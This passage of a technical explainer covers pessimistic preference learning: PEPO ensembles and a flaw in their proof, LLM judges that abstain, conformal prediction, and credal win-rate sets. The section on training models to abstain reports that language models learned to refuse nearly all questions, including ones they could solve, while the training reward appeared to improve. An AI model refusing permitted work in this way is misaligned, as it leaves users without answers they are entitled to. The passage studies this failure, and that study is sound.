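The guarantee depends only on the coverage of π*, so it needs only single-policy coverage. The developer doesn't have to know C(π*) or the policy that produced the data. When C(π*) is unknown, the number of comparisons needed grows with C(π*)² · |A| for χPO and with C(π*) · |A|² for PEPO. On these two factors alone, PEPO needs less data when the coverage coefficient C(π*) exceeds the number of responses |A|. The May version adds a second bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/(βN), which helps when the KL penalty is large.

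The bound is uninformative for small datasets. With the eleven comparisons, R = 3 and the logarithmic factors left out, the bound for competing with A is about 6, twice the range of the rewards. At 95 per cent confidence, the theorem also requires 19 members, more than the number of comparisons. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, so the theorem describes how the error depends on coverage but does not certify any trained model.

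#### How the proof gets low estimates in both orders

The formula adds 2 to n so that, for any number of comparisons and any true win rate, w / (n + 2) is at or below the true rate at least about one time in four. The simple frequency w/n doesn't guarantee this. If a response's true win rate is 95 per cent, w/n is too high after 95 per cent of single comparisons, because each win gives a frequency of 1.

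Because the members use separate data, the probability that all L of them overestimate a given win rate is at most e^(−2L/7). With enough members, it is very likely that every win rate has at least one estimate that is low enough. The proof applies this to every pair in both orders, A over B and B over A, and the two low estimates can come from different members. The pessimistic gap between two responses is the lowest reward any member gives the first minus the highest reward any member gives the second. When the members disagree, the gaps in the two orders sum to less than zero, and the win rates they imply sum to less than one.

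With overestimates ruled out, the shortfall depends only on how far PEPO underestimates the responses π* gives. The proof expresses this in terms of the average error over the data, which introduces the factor √C(π*), and then bounds that error. The bound falls with N but rises with L because each member is trained on only N/L comparisons. Barla and colleagues conclude that the best ensemble is the smallest one that ensures pessimism.

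#### A gap in the proof

The argument assumes that each member's policy reproduces the estimate w / (n + 2) in both orders. For a member trained on all ten comparisons of A and B, the reward gap would have to be log(8/4) = 0.69 for A over B and log(2/10) = −1.61 for B over A. A single policy cannot have both gaps because its gaps in the two orders are equal and opposite, which is the original limit on complementary models expressed in rewards.

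The February version avoids the conflict for win rates by adding the tie, but its rewards have the problems in the table above. The May version drops the tie and adds a positive number λ to the reward gap inside the logistic function, so training requires a smaller gap. If the recorded winner lost l of the pair's comparisons, the formula for λ simplifies to log((l + 2) / l). A tie produces a shift of the opposite sign.

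For A over B, λ is 0.69, and for B over A it is 0.22. The proof nevertheless treats the two resulting win rates as summing to one, which would require one λ to be the negative of the other. Maximising the objective as written gives a reward gap of

log((w + 2) / (l + 2))

or 0.92 for A over B. The implied win rates are 0.71 and 0.29, the same as after adding two imaginary wins for each side. The May adjustment is therefore a form of shrinkage towards one half, and it raises B's estimate as it lowers A's.

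Responses without data are also a problem. Suppose a fourth response, D, appears in no comparison and is far worse than the others. The estimate w / (n + 2) is zero for D against every opponent, but training doesn't change D's reward in any member of the ensemble. The members therefore agree on D, and taking the minimum doesn't lower its reward. Disagreement within the ensemble may support a weaker theorem, but the published proof does not establish the one stated.

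### Tests with a few responses

Barla and colleagues first tested PEPO on problems small enough to have known rewards. One problem has three possible responses, which make up 4, 93 and 3 per cent of the data. A policy that always gives the second response, which is the best, has a coverage coefficient of about 1.1, compared with 33 for a policy that always gives the third.

When the reference policy had the same proportions as the data, PEPO and χPO both did better than DPO, which sometimes overestimated one of the rare responses. The second test used the same data but a reference policy that gave the third response a probability of 99.95 per cent and each of the others 0.025 per cent. PEPO still found the best response, but χPO did not, because it estimates coverage from the reference policy and so treated the best response as barely covered and the third as well covered.

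Another version of the test removed the KL penalty and compared three ways of choosing a response: taking the one with the highest estimated reward, taking the one with the highest estimated reward after subtracting a chi-squared penalty, and taking the one whose lowest reward across an ensemble was highest. The ensemble method worked in both settings without any tie weight or tie penalty, which is evidence that the caution comes from taking the minimum across the ensemble. However, the test favors pessimistic methods because the best response is also by far the most common in the data.

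Another test had 20 responses, one with an average reward of 2.9 and the others with an average of 1. PEPO found the best response in all five repetitions at every ensemble size tried (two, three, five, seven and nine members). The ensemble of three learned fastest. The theorem's formula requires 32 members for 95 per cent confidence. With three, the proof guarantees only a 58 per cent chance that some member's estimate of a particular win rate is low enough.

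### Generating responses

PEPO's output policy is hard to compute for a language model because rescaling requires a sum over every possible response. Rejection sampling avoids the sum. The system draws a response from one member, then divides the lowest probability that any member gives the response by the probability that the drawing member gives it. It keeps the response with the resulting probability and otherwise draws again. In the two-member example without centring, the member trained on C's win gives C a probability of 0.80 and the other gives 0.29, so the system keeps C 36 per cent of the time when the first member draws it. On average it needs about two draws per response.

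The May version's algorithm omits a change to this rule that centring requires. Without this change, the rule gives a probability of 4.2 for keeping A when the same member draws it. Also dividing by that member's centring factor brings every such probability back to one or less.

The system needs more attempts to produce a response as the members diverge. In the language-model experiments, the chance of keeping a response fell towards zero with further training, and the system often reached its limit of about 16 attempts. Generating and judging the answers to 805 prompts took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU.

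Barla and colleagues also tried replacing the minimum with the members' average probability minus η times their standard deviation. This needed only about 1.2 attempts per answer and reduced the time to around 4 hours. With two members and η = 1, the formula gives the minimum, but they found that a value such as 0.1 worked better in practice. In the example, η = 0.1 removes most of the pessimism, giving C a score of 0.52 when its average probability is 0.54 and its minimum is 0.29.

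The main experiments used a faster method that takes the minimum one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the system finds the lowest probability that any member gives to each possible next token, then chooses the token whose lowest probability is highest. The 805 prompts took about 1.25 hours on an A100.

Taking the minimum for each token penalises disagreement more heavily than taking it over the whole response. Suppose one member assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two tokens of a response, and another assigns 0.1 and 0.9. Both give the whole response a probability of 0.09, so the minimum over the response is 0.09, but the product of the two token minima is 0.01. The February version states that the theorem does not cover this per-token method. The May version relates the method's shortfall to single-policy coverage but does not bound the estimation error,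 so the guarantee remains incomplete.

### Results with language models

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt counts as the winner and one of the others as the loser. Some answers came from proprietary models, so χPO's guarantee does not apply.

The members shared one frozen language model and differed only in small sets of added weights, each between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of the original model's size, which keeps the ensemble's memory use low. A larger Llama model compared each method's answers with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. The table gives each method's win rate after its best pass through the data.

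| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO, token by token | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| DPO | 69.3% | 85.3% |

PEPO scores 6.8 percentage points higher than DPO on Llama and 1.9 points higher on Mistral, where its score has a standard error of 1.2. All runs used the same random seed, so the standard errors do not include variation between training runs.

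Comparing each method at its best pass leaves out PEPO's more relevant advantage, which is that its win rate rose and then levelled off instead of dropping as DPO's did. This was with three members for Llama and two for Mistral and Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model. Adding more members made the results worse on Mistral and Zephyr, as the theory predicts when each member has less data. The May version also reports good results with Yi, a 34-billion-parameter model.

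Some of this stability may come from shorter training. With four members, each trains on a quarter of the data per pass and makes a quarter as many updates as DPO. On Llama, a pass took 0.90 hours, compared with 3.61 for DPO. A comparison after equal numbers of updates would separate the effect of the minimum from the effect of shorter training.

Ensembles can also improve results without pessimism, because averaging reduces random error. In a comparison on Llama after one pass, rejection sampling had a higher win rate than the token-by-token method but was slower. According to the February version, this comparison used the average with a small deduction for disagreement. An ensemble that only averages its members would therefore be an informative baseline.

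Barla and colleagues varied the parameter that the February version describes as the tie penalty and the May version as the shift λ, and found no substantial difference in performance. For simplicity, they kept it at 0.1 for every prompt and response. By May, they described the minimum over the ensemble as the main source of pessimism.

This is expected from the algebra. A constant tie penalty cancels, and a constant λ of 0.1 would lower A's fitted win rate over B only from 0.80 to 0.79. The theoretical shift would not work on data like UltraFeedback, where each pair usually has only one recorded comparison. The winner then has no losses, so λ is infinite and the comparison has no effect on training.

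The experiments measured answer quality but did not check whether PEPO's estimated win rates stay below the true ones. The published results come from the group that devised the method at EPFL, a Swiss university. C4DT's *PEPO*, a project page from EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, lists the software as still supported by that group's laboratory.

PEPO has a practical limitation even if the results hold up elsewhere. It produces a rule for combining several policies, not a single model that a developer could train further, so Barla and colleagues recommend it for the last stage of training. They also suggest that the system could answer "I do not know" when rejection sampling reaches its limit without keeping a response.

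## Abstaining from a comparison

A preference model can abstain by naming no winner for some pairs, which statisticians call a reject option. Abstaining implies nothing about the quality of either response, so it overestimates neither. It produces pessimism only if the model abstains for lack of evidence and the learner then treats the poorly tested response as a bad choice.

### Chow's rule

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the best rule for abstaining to work that Chow published in 1957. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If a beats b with probability p, the expected costs are

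predict a: 1 − p
predict b: p
abstain: d

Predicting the response with the larger win rate gives the smaller expected loss, which is one minus that win rate. The model should therefore predict a winner only if the larger win rate is at least 1 − d, and abstain otherwise. Swapping a and b exchanges the expected losses of the two predictions but leaves the larger win rate unchanged, so the rule treats both responses alike.

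The table applies the rule with d = 0.3 to the estimates that add one imaginary win per side.

| Pair | Larger win rate | Cost of predicting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.25 | Predict A |
| C and B | 0.67 | 0.33 | Abstain |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.50 | Abstain |

The smoothing produces these decisions, which a pessimist would approve of. With the maximum-likelihood win rate of 1, or the 0.90 from conservative DPO, the same rule predicts that C beats B. Even with smoothing, one more win for C would raise its estimate to 0.75, equal to A's, and the rule would accept the pair.

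The rule also rejects pairs with plenty of evidence. If one response had won 650 of 1,000 comparisons with another, its win rate would be about 0.65, and the model would abstain even though more comparisons would hardly change the estimate. Chow's rule depends on how often a prediction would be wrong, whether because the responses are evenly matched or, after smoothing, because they have been compared only a few times.

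*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, to follow the rule, the model only has to place each probability on the correct side of d and 1 − d. With d = 0.2, for example, win rates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A developer could therefore replace the estimated win rate with a lower bound and predict a winner only when that bound reaches 1 − d. At 80 per cent confidence, the lower bounds on the win rates against B are 0.62 for A and 0.20 for C, so d = 0.3 would reject both pairs and d = 0.4 would reject only the pair with C.

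The abstention rule becomes one-sided when the two possible errors have unequal losses. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for any set of losses: the model abstains when even the best prediction has an expected loss above d. Suppose wrongly preferring a challenger to the default B has a loss of 2 and wrongly preferring B has a loss of 1. With d = 0.3, the challenger needs a win rate of at least 0.85, while B needs only 0.70. The rule is more cautious about replacing a fixed default, so the developer has to decide which response to protect.

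### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option, lets a model abstain. Its two standard measures are coverage, the share of cases in which the model makes a prediction, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Franc and colleagues compare three ways to balance the two. A developer can set a penalty for abstaining, cap selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which is to predict only in the cases with the lowest expected error.

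With d = 0.3, the model accepts the ten comparisons of A with B and rejects the single comparison of C with B, so its coverage is 10/11, or 91 per cent. It predicts A every time and is wrong twice, for a selective risk of 20 per cent. A model that also predicted C's win would have been wrong in 2 of 11 cases, or 18 per cent. Abstaining therefore made the error rate on these data slightly worse, but one comparison is too little evidence to judge whether abstaining was a mistake.

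A limit on selective risk applies only to the pairs a model accepts. Franc and colleagues note that the underlying predictions for rejected cases can be arbitrary, because they don't affect selective risk. If a model accepts 600 of 1,000 pairs and gets 30 of them wrong, its selective risk is 5 per cent, even if its underlying predictions for the other 400 are all wrong.

Such a limit also does not apply to every kind of accepted pair. The 30 errors might all fall among 60 pairs that contain an unfamiliar style of response, and the model would be no better than a coin flip on those pairs. A policy trained on its verdicts could learn to write in that style, which would increase the share of unreliable verdicts.

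### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of possible outcomes with a guaranteed error rate. For a pair of responses, the set can contain either winner, both or neither.

The developer first collects calibration pairs for which people have stated a preference. Suppose there are 99 pairs, and the set should contain the true winner 90 per cent of the time. The developer ranks the model's predicted win rates for the true winners from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. For a new pair, the set includes every response whose predicted win rate is at least the cut-off.

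The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new pair could equally well have appeared anywhere among the calibration pairs. Its winner's predicted win rate is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is in the top 90 is at least 90 per cent. This holds however poor the preference model is.

| Cut-off | Set for A and B | Set for C and B |
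|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | Both |
| 0.7 | A | Neither |

The table uses the smoothed win rates. A cut-off of 0.3, typical of a weak model, keeps both C and B as possible winners, and a cut-off of 0.7 excludes both. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats both results as rejections because only a set with one member gives a clear prediction. In a complementary model, cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 each reject exactly the pairs that Chow's rule rejects when d = 0.3. Conformal prediction adds a way to choose the cut-off from data.

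The 90 per cent is an average over all pairs, including those whose set contains both possible winners and so cannot be wrong. If half of the sets contain both and the rest contain only one, all the errors fall among the sets with one, where the error rate can be 20 per cent.

The average can also hide poor coverage of rare cases (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Suppose 95 per cent of pairs involve familiar responses, and their sets contain the true winner 94 per cent of the time. The sets for the other 5 per cent could contain the winner only 14 per cent of the time, and the overall figure would still be 90 per cent. The book gives procedures that extend the guarantee to large subgroups chosen in advance. But exact guarantees for an individual case are impossible without assumptions about how the data arise (Barber, Candès and colleagues, *The limits of distribution-free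 conditional predictive inference*, 2019). For response C, the guarantee would have to hold for C itself, or at least for responses as poorly tested as C.

Policy training also breaks exchangeability, because the new policy writes responses unlike those in the calibration pairs.

### Partial orders from abstention

When a model abstains on some pairs from a longer list, the result is a partial order, a ranking in which some items remain incomparable. Cheng, Rademaker, De Baets and Hüllermeier proposed a method for learning such rankings in 2010. They trained an ensemble of models that each ranked all the items, and defined the support for a over b as the share of models that placed a above b. They kept a preference only if its support exceeded a threshold q of at least one half.

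Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011) point out in *Label Ranking with Abstention* that the preferences this method keeps can form a cycle, or can include a over b and b over c but not a over c. For example, three models that rank the items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B give two-thirds support to A over B, B over C and C over A, so any threshold below two-thirds keeps the whole cycle. The 2010 method therefore searches for the lowest threshold that produces no cycles, then adds any preferences that the others imply.

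Cheng and Hüllermeier remove the problem by taking the win rates from a single probability model of rankings. One model they use is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. Under Bradley–Terry, a win rate above q means a reward gap above log(q / (1 − q)), which is zero or more. If the gaps between a and b and between b and c both exceed this number, so does their sum, which is the gap between a and c. The model therefore also keeps a over c.

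With q = 0.7 and the smoothed win rates, the partial order for the running example contains only A over B, and C is incomparable with both. Nothing ranks above A or C, so a learner that must choose one response cannot use the order to decide between A, which is well tested, and C, which is untested.

Thresholding also needs more data than preference datasets usually contain. *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018) objects that estimating each win rate separately takes many comparisons of every pair. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs. The paper also uses "incomparable" for items too similar to separate, whereas Cheng and Hüllermeier use it for pairs whose order is uncertain, which is the only sense that applies to C and B.

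*Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) also uses similarity as the criterion. The learner abstains, incurring a fixed loss c, whenever the two inputs lie within a distance γ of each other, whatever the predicted win rate. It does so because a model whose scores change only gradually with its input gives near-identical inputs near-identical scores, and a small error can reverse their order. Mao and colleagues show that for such models, a low training loss gives no useful guarantee about ranking errors. Excluding close pairs restores a guarantee, which weakens as γ shrinks.

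Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, suggests that distance is a weak guide to errors. Without abstention, the model misordered 8.3 per cent of pairs. At the largest distance tested, the losses reported for different values of c imply that it rejected about 59 per cent of pairs and still misordered 6.4 per cent of the rest. In preference learning, this criterion would reject a pair of paraphrases even if people had compared them a thousand times, and would accept C against B if the two were worded differently enough.

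### Language-model judges that abstain

Developers use abstention when language models replace human judges. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which a model judges a pair only if it is confident that most people would agree. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger and more expensive model, and the system abstains if the last model is also unsure.

One method measures confidence by prompting the judge with example preferences from up to five annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaging the probabilities it predicts. With GPT-4 as the judge on one benchmark, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.22 to 0.10.

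They then choose the confidence threshold using about 500 pairs with human labels. Starting with the strictest threshold, they calculate an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people and keep lowering the threshold while the bound stays below the target. For instance, 22 accepted pairs with no disagreements establish 90 per cent agreement at 90 per cent confidence, because a judge that disagreed with people a tenth of the time would have only a 9.8 per cent chance of agreeing on all 22.

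*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses one judge and removes some of its position bias by averaging its preference over both orders of the responses. It accepts a verdict if the average is far enough from one half, so its rule has the same form as Chow's. For a 10 per cent error limit, the calibration test requires at least ten accepted pairs plus ten more for each error. It therefore allows 49 errors among 500 accepted pairs, while the test of Jung and colleagues allows about 40. Their test is stricter because its guarantee must hold for at least 90 per cent of possible calibration sets, whereas SCOPE's holds on average over them.

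Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, combine several judges by majority vote. Their method returns either one response as the winner or both responses, and limits wrong verdicts as a share of all pairs, including those on which the panel abstains. The error rate among accepted pairs can therefore be much higher than the limit when the panel accepts few pairs.

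| Method | Test data | Error limit | Pairs accepted | Errors among accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, three judges in sequence | Chatbot Arena | 15% of accepted pairs | 63% | 14% |
| Badshah and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter judge | MT-Bench | 10% of accepted pairs | 25% | 10% |
| Badshah and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter judge | Chatbot Arena | 10% of accepted pairs | 58% | 10% |
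| Cheng and colleagues, one model with three prompts | Emotional support | 10% of all pairs | 97% | 10% |
| Cheng and colleagues, one model with three prompts | Social chat | 10% of all pairs | 50% | 20% |

The last two rows have the same limit, and wrong verdicts made up just under 10 per cent of all pairs in both. In the social chats, the judges accepted only half of the pairs, so about a fifth of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

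Calibration matters. Jung and colleagues tested a rule that accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever its stated probability was at least 85 per cent. Agreement with people reached 85 per cent in only 0.1 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data. Their calibrated sequence of models reached that level in 91 per cent of splits, and used GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of its verdicts.

Two newer papers extend these methods. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two candidates, as in best-of-N sampling. It first narrows the list, then picks a winner only if the judge's confidence is high enough. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets a judge with low confidence search the web before it abstains and flags the case for a person, though its judge grades single answers as right or wrong.

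All these judges abstain when their verdict is doubtful, often because people disagree about the pair. On pairs that Jung and colleagues' system accepted, an average of 90 per cent of human annotators sided with the majority, compared with 82 per cent on pairs it rejected. But a judge's confidence doesn't depend on how many people have compared the two responses.

### What to do with a rejected pair

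After the model abstains, the learner still needs a reward for C, or at least a decision about C. Cheng and colleagues suggest human review but do not specify its design. If people cannot decide which of the pair is better, the developer can drop the pair, score it as a draw or give C a low fallback value.

The table shows each choice for the running data, with a KL penalty of β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability. A's reward is 1.39 and B's is zero in every case.

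| Treatment of C's comparison with B | C's reward | Policy: A | Policy: B | Policy: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep C's win, with the gap capped at 3 | 3 | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| Drop the pair | Undetermined; 0.69 if training leaves C halfway | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Score it as half a win each | 0 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Use C's 80% lower bound as a fallback | −1.39 | 76% | 19% | 5% |

#### Dropping the pair

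Without the comparison, no term in the log-likelihood contains C's reward, so every value of that reward fits the data equally well. With DPO, C ends up between A and B, as in the PEPO ensemble member that was not trained on C's win. C gets twice B's probability although the remaining data contain no evidence about C. In a neural reward model, C's reward would depend on which other responses C resembles.

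Dropping many uncertain pairs also leaves a training set of clear wins. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training on such a set made DPO overconfident about close pairs. So a reward model can be overconfident even if the judge that labeled its training data abstained carefully.

#### Scoring it as one half

Recording half a win for each side gives C the same reward as B and a predicted win rate of 0.5. Like other shrinkage towards one half, this hedging gives no lower bound on C's true win rate.

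The effect of the hedge also depends on the opponent. If the model had instead abstained on C against A, each would have received half a win, and C, the untested response, would have tied with A for the highest reward. A learner could then raise a response's reward by having it compared with strong opponents in pairs too close or too unfamiliar for the model to judge.

#### A low fallback value

Setting C's reward to its lower bound reduces C's probability to 5 per cent, from a starting share of a third. This is the only pessimistic treatment of the three, and it works only if the fallback is low enough. If C beats B just 5 per cent of the time, its true reward is −2.94, so a fallback of −1.39 is too high.

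In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse fallback values for a different task, in which a language model can stop partway through a reasoning problem. Stopping earns a fixed reward, which represents the value of passing the problem to a person or a better model. The model stops when the expected reward from continuing falls below this amount. They prove that this rule is never worse than always continuing or always taking the fallback, provided the model can estimate the expected reward exactly. In the running example, answering with B is the equivalent of stopping, and its reward is zero. The learner should therefore choose C only if a cautious estimate of C's reward is above zero.

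Abstention alone does not show which response to mark down. With d = 0.3, the model abstains from comparing C with B and A with C, so all three responses are affected. Lowering all three rewards by the same amount would leave the gaps between them unchanged. To single out C, the learner needs the number of comparisons behind each response, a default such as B, or some other measure of uncertainty about individual responses.

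An ensemble can supply that measure. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains several Bradley–Terry reward models on resampled data and subtracts a penalty for their disagreement from the reward. Suppose three models give A rewards of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and give C −0.3, 1.7 and 3.7. C has the higher average, 1.7 against 1.4, but subtracting one standard deviation puts A ahead, 1.24 to 0.07. The penalty grows with disagreement, so the learner doesn't need a threshold for accepting or rejecting pairs. The minimum that Barla and colleagues take over an ensemble of policies works similarly, without any decision to abstain.

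### Training models to abstain from answering

A developer might instead reward the preference model for abstaining and let it learn when to do so. Results from 2026 give reasons for caution, although they concern language models that abstain from answering questions, not from comparing responses.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study training that awards 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best policy is Chow's rule with d = 1 / (1 + λ), so for λ = 4.5 the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is at least 82 per cent. They prove that training can instead lead the model to abstain almost always.

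Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on easy questions and 50 per cent of the time on equally common hard ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses λ = 4.5, an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and a hard one loses 1.75. Answering everything earns −0.65 per question, refusing everything earns 0, and answering only the easy questions earns 0.225. If the same internal signal governs both kinds of question, the strong push to refuse hard ones also makes the model less likely to answer easy ones.

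The KL penalty is meant to move the model back towards its original behaviour, but its effect weakens as refusals increase. If the model answers with probability σ(v), the gradients of both the reward and the penalty with respect to v contain the factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). This factor is about 0.1 when the model answers 88 per cent of questions and 0.001 when it answers one in a thousand. Both gradients therefore become small, and the model stays close to total refusal for a very long time. Meanwhile its average reward rises from −0.65 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

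Within ten training steps, language models in Che and colleagues' experiments stopped answering questions that they could still solve. A common way of rescaling rewards made this worse. Once answers became rare, it made the effective penalty 1 regardless of λ, which moved the threshold for answering to 50 per cent.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that the share of questions answered by models trained to abstain settles into a narrow range, and that changing the reward for abstaining barely moved it. Their alternative trains the model only for accuracy, then withholds answers whose estimated confidence is below an adjustable threshold. When answering the same share of questions, it had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than those of three methods that train abstention directly. Che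 and colleagues likewise recommend training the model to report its confidence with every answer and applying the threshold only when the model is used. The judges of Jung, Badshah and their colleagues already separate these two steps, so a developer can change how often they abstain without retraining them.

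## Intervals and sets of probabilities for win rates

A model can give a range of win rates for each pair instead of withholding a verdict. At 95 per cent confidence, the eleven comparisons put A's win rate against B between 44 and 97 per cent, and C's win rate against B between 3 and 100 per cent. The ranges for both responses in a pair can start low, because their lower ends do not have to add up to 100 per cent.

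### Lower and upper win rates

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all consistent with the evidence. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, cite the philosopher Isaac Levi (1980) for credal sets and the statistician Peter Walley (1991) for lower and upper probabilities. They also explain that a single distribution can be too restrictive because low confidence in an event forces high confidence in its complement, even though someone with little information may reasonably have low confidence in both. The limit on complementary models is a case of this problem.

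Write L and U for the lower and upper win rates, and suppose every comparison has a winner. Taking minima and maxima over the distributions P in the credal set gives

L(a beats b) = min P(a beats b) = min [1 − P(b beats a)] = 1 − max P(b beats a) = 1 − U(b beats a)

and therefore

L(a beats b) + L(b beats a) = 1 − [U(a beats b) − L(a beats b)]

The two lower win rates add up to one minus the width of the interval. They come from different distributions in the set, and under each distribution the two win rates still sum to one. If the set contains the true distribution, neither lower win rate is higher than the true win rate, so the pair is conservative in both directions.

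| Win rate | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| B over A | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| C over B | 0.03 | 1 |
| B over C | 0 | 0.97 |
| A over C | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows use no assumption about how the pairs are related. Assuming Bradley–Terry would hardly narrow their ranges. It puts A's reward at 3.66 or less and C's at −3.66 or more, so A's win rate over C could still be as high as 0.999.

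### Ignorance is not a tie

The lower win rates of A and B sum to 0.47. A model that allows ties could give the same two win rates and a tie probability of 0.53, but it would then predict that about 53 of the next 100 comparisons will have no winner. The credal set predicts a winner in every comparison, and the remaining 0.53 reflects the developer's uncertainty about how often that winner will be A.

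Ignorance should shrink as comparisons accumulate, while a true tie rate stays the same. If A won 80 of 100 comparisons, the two lower win rates would sum to 0.83, and if it won 800 of 1,000, they would sum to 0.95. A model can represent both ignorance and ties by using a set of distributions over three outcomes (A wins, B wins, or they tie). The lower win rate of A is then one minus the upper probability that B wins or the two tie.

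Some ranges do not narrow with more data. *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) concentrates on data in which each outcome has its own probability, like tosses of differently biased coins. If some judges prefer A to B nine times in ten and others only half the time, A's win rate ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 depending on the judge, even after a million comparisons. A learner that has to satisfy every group of judges needs this range, but the range does not measure how little evidence there is.

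### Building the set

Confidence intervals work for A and C because each has its own record against B. A language model's responses seldom have such a record, so a developer has to use evidence from similar responses.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, keep every distribution whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the maximum likelihood. The likelihood of C's single win is C's win rate, which has a maximum of 1, so C's interval runs from α to 1. With α = 0.15, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence in large samples, C's interval is 0.15 to 1 and A's is 0.50 to 0.96.

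These intervals are narrower than the exact ones because large-sample theory does not hold for a single comparison. If C's true win rate is just below 0.15, C wins its one comparison almost 15 per cent of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate.

To apply the method to a neural network, Löhr and colleagues weight each training example by its similarity to the new case. An example with nearly the same internal representation counts as almost one observation, and one with a very different representation counts as almost none. If the weights sum to e, the set contains the distributions within a KL divergence of log(1/α)/e from the local estimate. Response D from the discussion of PEPO appears in no comparison, so a preference model built this way would give it a range of almost 0 to 1. Löhr and colleagues tested the method on classification and reinforcement learning, but not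 on preferences, and report that it avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance.

Other sets represent doubt about the labels. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, treat each label as a constraint, such as a probability of at least 0.9 for the recorded winner. They train a network with two outputs, one to minimise the loss under the least favourable label distribution that satisfies the constraint and the other to minimise it under the most favourable. The credal set contains all the probabilities between the two outputs.

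On the running data, the two outputs would settle at 0.72 and 0.82 for A over B, and at 0.9 and 1 for C over B. Both intervals are 0.1 wide, although A has ten comparisons and C has one. C has the higher lower bound, so a learner that maximises the lower bound would choose C. Wang and Chau say that this kind of uncertainty is separate from the uncertainty due to limited data. A developer who wants pessimism about C needs to account for the uncertainty due to limited data.

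### Choosing a response

A credal set does not determine a choice without a decision rule. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares three such rules: worst-case expected value (Γ-maximin), maximality and E-admissibility. Interval dominance is a simpler test that compares only the endpoints of each option's range of expected values.

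The table applies all four to the choice between A, B and C. The value of a response is its win rate over the default B, and B counts as 0.5. The 60 per cent intervals are 0.62 to 0.92 for A and 0.20 to 1 for C. They combine the 80 per cent lower bounds used earlier with matching upper bounds.

| Rule | Which responses remain | 95% intervals | 60% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected value | The one with the highest lower value | B | A |
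| Interval dominance | Those whose upper value is at least every other response's lower value | A, B, C | A, C |
| Maximality | Those that no single alternative beats under every distribution | A, B, C | A, C |
| E-admissibility | Those that are best under at least one distribution | A, B, C | A, C |

Worst-case expected value returns one response unless there is an exact tie. The other three rules return a set that always includes C, because C might beat B every time.

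The three set-valued rules can disagree when the uncertainty about different responses is linked. Suppose a fourth response is a copy of A with a mistake added, so its win rate over B is always 0.05 below A's. Interval dominance keeps this response because its 95 per cent interval, 0.39 to 0.92, overlaps A's, but maximality removes it because A is better under every distribution.

Suppose the judges follow one of two guidelines, and the developer doesn't know which. Under the first, A beats B 90 per cent of the time and C beats B 20 per cent of the time. Under the second, A beats B 20 per cent of the time and C beats B 90 per cent of the time. E-admissibility removes B because it is never the best response. Maximality keeps B because neither A nor C beats it more than half the time under both guidelines. The worst-case rule chooses B because A and C could each beat it only 20 per cent of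 the time.

A policy that answers with A half the time and C half the time has a win rate of 0.55 over B under either guideline. Once the developer allows mixtures, maximality removes B and the worst-case rule picks the even mixture.

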